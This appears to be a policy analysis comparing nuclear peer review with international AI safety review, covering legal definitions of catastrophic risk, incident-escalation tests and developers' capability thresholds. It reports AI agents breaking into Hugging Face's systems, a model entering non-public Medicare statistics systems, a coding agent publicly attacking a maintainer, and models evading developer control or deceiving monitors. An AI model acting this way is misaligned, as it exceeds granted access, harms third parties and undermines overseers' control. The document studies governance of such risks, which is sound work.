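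The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets principles rather than common numerical limits. Article 6 requires a party to improve its existing plants and to shut down those it cannot improve "as soon as practically possible". The party may consider its energy supply and the economic effects when it decides the timing of a shutdown. By 2015 the convention had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran.

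The convention's wide membership did not give its reviewers much power over the worst plants. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed their oldest Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009 because the European Union made closure a condition of joining. The convention's reviewers had no comparable benefit to withhold.

The Fukushima accident exposed the same weakness. In 2010, months before the accident, Japan reported to the other parties that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. Hibbs concludes that Japan had fallen short on licensing, rulemaking and oversight, particularly on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants. The convention gave the other parties no means to compel Japan to improve.

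A common limit on core damage frequency might not have caught the problem either. Safety assessments long tended to leave out tsunamis, so a plant could meet the limit and still be vulnerable to one. Zheng and colleagues blame a degraded safety culture, and note that opportunities to build tsunami protection were put off in 2008. A reviewer who asked what had happened to those plans would have learned more than one who asked for the core damage frequency. As far as the public record shows, the peer reviews did not lead Japan to act on the plans in time.

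### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Soon after Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA peer reviews and safety standards compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to Article 18, which deals with the design and construction of plants.

The Swiss text contained no numbers. It would have required countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The same objectives would have applied to existing plants. The parties would still have had to decide what these objectives required in practice.

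Most countries could accept the amendment for new reactors, so the dispute was about old ones. Countries that operated old reactors, including the United States, argued that adding modern safety features would be prohibitively expensive and in some cases impossible, so the plants would have to close.

This reflected two different ways of regulating old plants, which Zheng and colleagues describe. France reviews each plant every ten years and compares it with the requirements for modern ones. The latest reviews of its 900-megawatt reactors led to expensive modifications that brought them closer to France's newest design. In the United States, once a plant is adequately safe, the NRC can add a requirement only if it shows that the gain in safety would be substantial and would justify the cost. The amendment would have moved the world towards the French approach.

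Commercial interests also played a part. One American design keeps a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while a French and a Russian design catch it in a structure outside. According to Hibbs, vendors urged their governments to ensure the new rule did not favour a competitor's design.

The amendment needed a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three quarters of the parties. After eight days of debate in April 2014, some parties were still not persuaded. By the time they met again in Vienna in February 2015, opponents of the amendment had made it nearly certain that a nonbinding statement would replace it.

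That statement, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular assessments to identify improvements that would bring them closer to that objective, and for operators to make those that are reasonably practicable. The parties agreed to address these principles in their later national reports. France's regulator, which had supported the amendment, considered the outcome a setback because it added no legal obligations.

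Disagreement between governments defeated the amendment, not a lack of measures. Engineers on both sides knew how to calculate core damage frequencies and releases, and the calculations showed that older designs were less safe. Governments disagreed because they could foresee whose plants would fail. Better measures of AI hazards might produce a similar disagreement, since they would show more clearly which companies and countries stood to lose from a limit.

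### What reviewers shared without common limits

The IAEA launched its plant review missions in 1982, four years before the NRC adopted its safety goals. It has since sent them to countries with different criteria or none. This is good evidence that international review can begin before everyone agrees on how much risk is too much.

Nuclear peer review is much weaker evidence that review can do without common measures of any kind. A Finnish and an American engineer may disagree about whether a 3 in 100,000 chance of core damage is acceptable, but they agree on what core damage is, and either can follow the other's calculation and find the pump that matters most. Fuel overheats without cooling in every country. Dose has an international unit, although the Americans calculate it with older weighting factors. Reviewers also share a library of written standards, which the IAEA began publishing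 in 1958.

AI reviewers may have far fewer common measures than nuclear reviewers. If two testers get different scores from the same model because they wrote different prompts, they don't yet have a common quantity like the one Finnish and American engineers share. No established theory converts a model's score on a test of network attacks into an amount of damage, the way physics and medical data connect a release of caesium to the cancer risk of someone living nearby.

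This reply is weaker against the findings that missions typically make. A reviewer needs little nuclear physics to see that gauges are overdue for calibration. It would be just as easy to see that an AI company had skipped a test its own policy required. But the people who wrote the calibration standard knew from experience and analysis that a faulty gauge can mislead operators during an accident. People writing a similar standard for AI would have much less evidence about which practices prevent harm.

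## How laws, companies and countries define AI hazards

Nuclear engineers agree on what core damage is, but reviewers of AI safety would work from texts that cover different harms. American state laws cover deaths, serious injuries and property damage, while European and Chinese texts also cover harm to rights and to society.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a very large accident. The accident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.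 The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027. The firm's later note, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), gives the amended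 definition, which uses California's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The Assembly's version of the amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) also has the same causes as California's definition, and does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage.

These figures describe only the size of the accident. Neither state sets a probability above which the risk becomes "material", whereas Britain's nuclear targets pair a death toll with a maximum frequency. If Corvane's newest model had a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, one reviewer could call that risk material and another could call it remote, and the definition would not settle the disagreement. The definition also doesn't specify how to estimate that probability. The law leaves each large developer to define and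 assess its own capability thresholds.

The list of causes may exclude more than the figures do. If a criminal gang used Corvane's model to destroy $3 billion of equipment at a group of refineries, with a gang member approving every step, the damage would be three times the legal figure. But the risk of such an attack seems to fall outside the definition, because a human supervises the attack, the model obeys its user, and nobody builds a weapon of the listed types.

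### Wider definitions

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no threshold in deaths or euros. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the code's four high-risk domains as weapons of the kinds California names, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The gang's attack would be a cyber risk under the code, regardless of who approved the steps.

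The two systems also use different thresholds for training computation. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk category once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, while California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be in the EU's category but not California's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic" for broad effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. Help with a biological weapon therefore counts as malicious use in the report but as a systemic risk under European law. Two reviewers who agree that a company neglects systemic risk could mean different things.

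China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, groups risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and knock-on effects on society, the environment and ethics. It covers loss of control and access to weapons knowledge, as well as issues such as AI's effect on employment. Under the framework, organisations should grade risks by where they use the AI, how capable it is and how widely they deploy it.

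Developers' lists are shorter. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, while only some considered persuasion and, to some extent, deception. Raman and colleagues consider this too narrow. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only the malicious use of model capabilities, but they widened it after policy developments and workshop feedback. Their definition of an intolerable risk now includes human rights, inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". An international team would struggle with the last item because an American and a Chinese reviewer may disagree about which changes are unwelcome.

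| Text | Harm it counts | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Death, serious injury, property damage | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, evasion of control |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Health, safety, security, rights, society | "Significant impact", no figure | Capabilities of the strongest general-purpose models; the code names weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control |
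| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Physical, economic and social harm | No figure | Malicious use, malfunction, broad social effects |
| China's governance framework | Security, social, environmental and ethical harm | No casualty or damage figure; grades by setting, capability and scale | Flaws in the technology, its use, knock-on effects |
| Raman and colleagues | Safety, rights, inequality, economy, values | "Severe", no general figure | Misuse, failures, chains of events |

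All five rows include help with weapons and some form of lost control, so a review team could begin with those. For other harms, the finding can depend on which text the team uses. Suppose employers use a model to screen job applicants, and it wrongly rejects 2 million people because of their ethnicity. This would not be a catastrophe under the American laws, because it causes no deaths or property damage. Under the European definition it could be a serious harm to fundamental rights, although discrimination is not one of the code's four named domains.

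The American definitions also apply to each incident separately. If a model carries out 40 unsupervised thefts in a year and each destroys or takes $50 million of property, the total is $2 billion, but no theft comes near the threshold. One theft of $1.1 billion would exceed it. Measured by expected harm per year, as in the imaginary finding about Corvane, the 40 thefts would be worse.

The narrow definitions still have the advantage of covering harms that are quick to measure. Officials can count the dead and estimate the cost of a damaged refinery within weeks. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which is separate from its definition of systemic risk, includes breaches of any EU law that protects fundamental rights. To use it, a developer would have to list every obligation under those laws, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a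 breach in its own data. This wider definition includes more of what governments care about, but two teams are less likely to apply it in the same way.

### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

People who agree on the harm may still disagree about how much of it to attribute to a model, because a terrorist can also use a library, a search engine or a competitor's model. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world with these other tools but without the new model. Raman and colleagues advise developers to separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing with "appropriate base cases".

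The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 1% chance of success, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.2. Suppose also that reviewers compare each model with the best one already on sale and object to any increase above 25%.

| Model | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 20% | 20% |
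| Second | 1.4% | 20% | 44% |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 20% | 149% |
| Tenth | 6.2% | 20% | 519% |

All ten models pass, although the attacker's chance has risen sixfold. Reviewers who compared each model with a world without AI would have objected to the second one. The order of release matters too. If Corvane and a competitor finish identical models in the same month, the first one released adds 20% and the second adds nothing.

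Developers can reasonably reply that holding back the second model would achieve little, since attackers would just use the first. That is especially true if anyone can download the first model, because nobody can recall the copies. The moving baseline is often the right one for deciding on a single release, but an international team that wants to know whether the danger is growing needs a baseline with a fixed date.

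Nuclear regulators also look at changes, but they have a running total of the plant's risk. If the operator of the invented reactor made ten changes that each added 5 in 10 million to its core damage frequency, each might look negligible, but any reviewer could see that the plant's total had risen from 3 to 3.5 in 100,000.

California's law has a partial safeguard. It excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, but only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can cite a textbook to claim the exclusion, but not a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not set a baseline for models that act by themselves.

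### Rating nuclear accidents afterwards

Once an accident has happened, reviewers no longer need to predict the harm. The nuclear field rates accidents on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It has seven levels, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance, and its designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on three criteria and give it the highest resulting level. The criteria are its effects on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the loss of defence in depth, the layers of backup that prevent accidents.

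Nuclear Engineering International gives examples for each level. Chernobyl is level 7. Level 5 includes the Three Mile Island accident and the 1957 Windscale fire in Britain, which released radioactive material. Level 4 includes a 1999 accident at Tokaimura, Japan, that exposed workers to fatal doses of radiation. Level 3 includes a 1989 fire at Vandellos, Spain, that knocked out safety systems and nearly caused an accident. Breaching a plant's operating limits is level 1.

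The Vandellos rating is the most useful precedent for AI because a plant can reach level 3 without hurting anyone. The scale gives officials a common way to discuss a near miss while there is still time to learn from it. But the ratings depend on what officials know at the time. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to level 7 a month later.

### A test for international AI incidents

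Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with three outcomes in place of seven levels. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
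3. Did a model assist with one of the listed types of weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? If so, assessors escalate at once, whether or not any harm has followed.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors treat them as one.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and did it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
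6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Has it done irreversible harm in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion copies the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth addresses the problem of the 40 thefts. It comes from European financial regulation, which requires banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause.

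Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten cases and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The escalated cases included a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude and a wave of sexualised fake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

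Ten cases chosen and judged by the test's own designers are weak evidence that it works. The severity step is especially shaky. Gomez and colleagues report that the fake images escalated on severity when they assessed the images as a group, but did not reach the required level in any single category of harm on numerical scales. Distress and loss of dignity did not fit well on those scales. Another team could easily have kept to the numbers and discarded the case.

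Some harms occur continuously rather than as distinct incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by the presence of harm would be triggered every week. They suggest that developers track the rate and report abnormal rises, as banks do with fraud. This would raise the baseline problem again, because a developer that reset its "normal" rate every year could miss a slow increase.

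### The Hugging Face break-in under two definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and its definition has four branches:

- Someone obtains, alters or removes a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
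- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

On its facts alone, the break-in is probably not covered by the Californian definition. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion does not meet any of the first three branches, even if the developer has plainly lost control. The fourth branch applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI, not if they merely did something OpenAI had not foreseen. It also exempts deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so lawyers could argue about what the test was for.

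Under the eight-criterion test, however, the break-in would be at least an alert. It would meet the near-miss criterion, since other developers test similar agents and could have the same weakness. An assessor could also find a loss of developer control and escalate immediately, because AI caused the break-in and the agents were operating inside another company's systems. A cautious assessor might not escalate. Gomez and colleagues rated one case as only an alert, although they had filed it under loss of control. In that case, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

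The two definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Failing to report under a state law can lead to a fine, so legislators have reason to define the duty narrowly. An unnecessary international alert only takes other governments some time to read. Still, a country that used California's definition to decide what to report to other governments would probably have reported nothing in July.

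### The American and Chinese incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, and the Chinese government on "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, since Trump prefers the new term for the same technology.

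The lack of a public threshold for alerts matters more. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal shortly before the summit as a system for incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later spoke of swift notice of any "serious incident". As of 17 November, public statements did not specify what would qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). That agreement is a rule about conduct and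 does not define when an official should send an alert.

EconoTimes also mentions an incident that shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, American officials might have considered the incident a testing mistake too small to report, while Chinese officials might have considered it an American cyberattack.

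Countries have set up nuclear warning systems without a precise threshold. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the American and Soviet risk reduction centres of 1987 as a common model for the new channel. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which countries adopted within months of Chernobyl, requires notice of a release that could cross a border and be "of radiological safety significance for another State", but it doesn't define significance numerically.

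A country that hides a large nuclear release is likely to be found out. Swedish monitors detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. But Gomez and colleagues note that for most AI incidents, the developer holds almost all the early evidence and has the least reason to report it. A model that escapes from a test, for example, may leave traces only in the logs of its developer and of whoever it attacked. Among the exceptions are the state-run influence campaigns in Gomez and Machado (2026), *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, which left no signal in any developer's systems and were revealed by intelligence agencies and journalists.

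## How AI capability thresholds are set and disputed

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds to try to judge whether a model is dangerous before an incident happens. Each threshold describes a level of AI ability at which a company's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

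The promise let each company choose the basis for its thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company could use what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight signatories had not published one by December 2025. Nine of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds.

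### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

A threshold is one step in a longer chain. For cyber attack, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. **Threat scenario.** The developer's staff describe how a model could lead to severe harm. For example, a gang with few skilled hackers might use one to attack hundreds of companies at once.
2. **Described capability.** They write down what the model would have to be able to do. Google DeepMind defines its levels as the smallest set of capabilities that such a scenario requires.
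3. **Test.** They measure something related to that capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives scores from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model breaks into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.
4. **Determination.** People decide whether the model has the capability. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can help to rule out a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI also considers attacks by human experts, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests, and then makes a "holistic judgment".
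5. **Safeguard.** The determination triggers protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs them before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The step from test result to determination is probably the weakest. A model's score of 76% on practice systems doesn't measure how often it would get into a real hospital's network. Models also improve between assessments, so Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

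### Three companies' thresholds for cyber attack

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of the three main developers in July 2026. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's single level describes the harm a model would add, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

| Developer and level | What a model must do to reach it | Baseline |
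|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
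| Anthropic | No threshold | None |

This comparison also holds for newer documents. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the same cyber wording. It adds a lower tier of "tracked" capabilities for weapons and for misbehaving models, but not for cyber attack. OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet Californian and European law, has three cyber tiers, and the top two closely follow the wording of High and Critical.

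Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In an earlier version, Anthropic wrote that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was "not clear at present". It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, according to Anterola and colleagues, but under this policy no result would require it to add safeguards. It addresses legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents.

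A company that sets its own thresholds can also change what it has committed to do when it reaches them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. An IAEA team that returns to a nuclear plant after 18 months can check it against much the same standards as before, but a team that returned to an AI company might find that the company had replaced the commitments it had come to check.

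### One model under two thresholds

Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer, builds a model that can break into the networks of mid-sized companies without human help. Without AI, criminals make 20,000 attempts a year on such companies, succeed 1% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. With the model, they make 30,000 attempts and succeed 2% of the time, raising the total to $300 million.

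This model would reach OpenAI's High level because it automates whole attacks on reasonably defended targets. Whether it reaches Google DeepMind's level depends on if an extra $200 million a year counts as "severe", a term for which the framework sets no dollar figure. Reviewers who used the $1 billion figure from California's law would say it does not, although that figure applies to a single incident, not a yearly total.

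A model might be unable to carry out an attack alone but make tens of thousands of criminals much more effective. The harm could easily be severe, yet it's unclear whether the model would meet the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 version, raised this problem and called the threshold vague. The framework mentions automation only as one way to remove bottlenecks, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

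Google DeepMind sets its thresholds against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, so a long series of small increases in harm would eventually count. But when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers what other companies' public models can do, and that baseline moves as those models change. If they are equally capable and poorly protected, it regards the extra risk from its own release as probably low.

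The companies use different baselines for biological weapons. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons appears to use a world with the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A model that adds little to the 2023 tools might add a good deal to those of 2021.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold for cyber attack might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is like a rule that every car with an engine above two litres needs an extra filter. Engine size is easy to check but only loosely related to exhaust emissions.

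Risk thresholds could let a company use the same limit for cyber attacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide, after seeing the results, that a risk above it is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and they warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Japan's nuclear utilities might likewise produce low estimates if they had to meet a strict core damage target.

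Their recommendation is to use both. A company should choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions. For Corvane, the calculation might look like this:

- The company accepts at most $100 million a year of added expected harm.
- It expects 5,000 attempts a year with its model, each doing $2 million of damage if it succeeds. The model may therefore raise the success rate by at most one percentage point, since 5,000 × 0.01 × $2 million is $100 million.
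- Its experts judge that success would rise by one point once a model could solve 60% of the tasks in a practice network. Corvane sets its capability threshold at 50% to leave a margin.

Staff can then test each new model against the 50% threshold without estimating the harm again. But the threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If criminals actually made 50,000 attempts a year, the same one-point rise would add $1 billion of harm, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

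American nuclear regulation similarly uses core damage frequency as a proxy for a limit on cancer deaths, but a study of actual plants linked the two. Corvane's link between a 60% score and a one-point rise is a guess. Anterola and colleagues found that real companies also set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and allied safety organisations have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. They write mainly about military AI, but their argument applies to thresholds in general. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should calculate the size of a risk, and elected bodies and regulators should decide how much of it to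 accept. He regarded experts doing both jobs as a sign of an autocratic society.

Capability thresholds make this transfer of power hard to see. When a company decides not to require safeguards until a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, it accepts whatever risk comes from models just below that level. It publishes no figure for that risk, so the public has nothing definite to object to.

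The nuclear record is more mixed than Khlaaf and West suggest. The public did help shape the American safety goals, but Swedish operators set their own core damage targets, which they must justify. For AI, California's legislature decided how many deaths count as a catastrophe and left companies to set the capability thresholds.

The developers reply that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Participants gave similar reasons at a meeting held during the AI Action Summit by the British AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues' paper has the same title), mentions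 that the systems are new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that general-purpose models have too many uses to analyse easily.

The developers have a good case on cyber attacks. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A model that added $1 billion of damage a year would raise the central estimate by 0.2%, an increase nobody could detect in the totals, even afterwards.

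But uncertainty about the size of a risk is no reason to let companies choose the limit. The NRC adopted its 0.1% goals even though comparing a plant with them directly was expensive and uncertain. Some participants at the summit meeting said that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Koessler and colleagues share the developers' doubts about estimates but still consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Even Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

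### What the experts told the OECD and Oxford

In September and October 2024, the OECD's AI experts group, Oxford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI jointly surveyed experts on AI thresholds. The OECD also held a public consultation with 45 participants. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both. Of the 379 experts invited to the survey, 166 took part and 116 finished. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

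| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most with the one that companies alone should set thresholds. They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They supported international harmonisation (1.14) more strongly than numerical thresholds (0.62), so many apparently thought that countries could share a threshold without putting a number on it.

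Experts from the private sector were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the other experts mildly agreed (0.70). The private-sector experts also showed less support for telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

Schuett and colleagues warn that they did not ask respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and that the survey may have implied they are. The answers also predate the European code of practice and California's SB 53. Both leave developers to write their own thresholds, which is close to the option these experts liked least, though the code requires developers' risk tiers to be measurable and California requires large developers to publish their approach.

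### When a developer cannot tell

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with the company's third level of safeguards as a precaution. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

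Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the second level of safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which made doubt about those capabilities important. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's evidence included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. None of this evidence measured the chance of an attack, so Anthropic had to judge what counted as far away.

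Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. Google DeepMind identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

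OpenAI also says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might reach the High level for cyber attack, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached that level.

The same question came up at the Critical level six months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. The evidence was expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

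OpenAI also slowed its training programme because of both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The delay suggests that a company's own threshold can have real consequences for it, although it is hard to know how much of the delay was due to the threshold rather than the break-in.

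The doubt was gone by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold and gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

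OpenAI's Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples are browser software and one operating system, which a strict reader could say isn't many. OpenAI applied the Critical label anyway, so the vagueness of "many" did not delay the stronger safeguards in this case. A company in more of a hurry could have used the same word to postpone them.

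Neither announcement names who made the decision or mentions any disagreement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. A visiting review team would need the group's records to find out whether anyone objected, and why.

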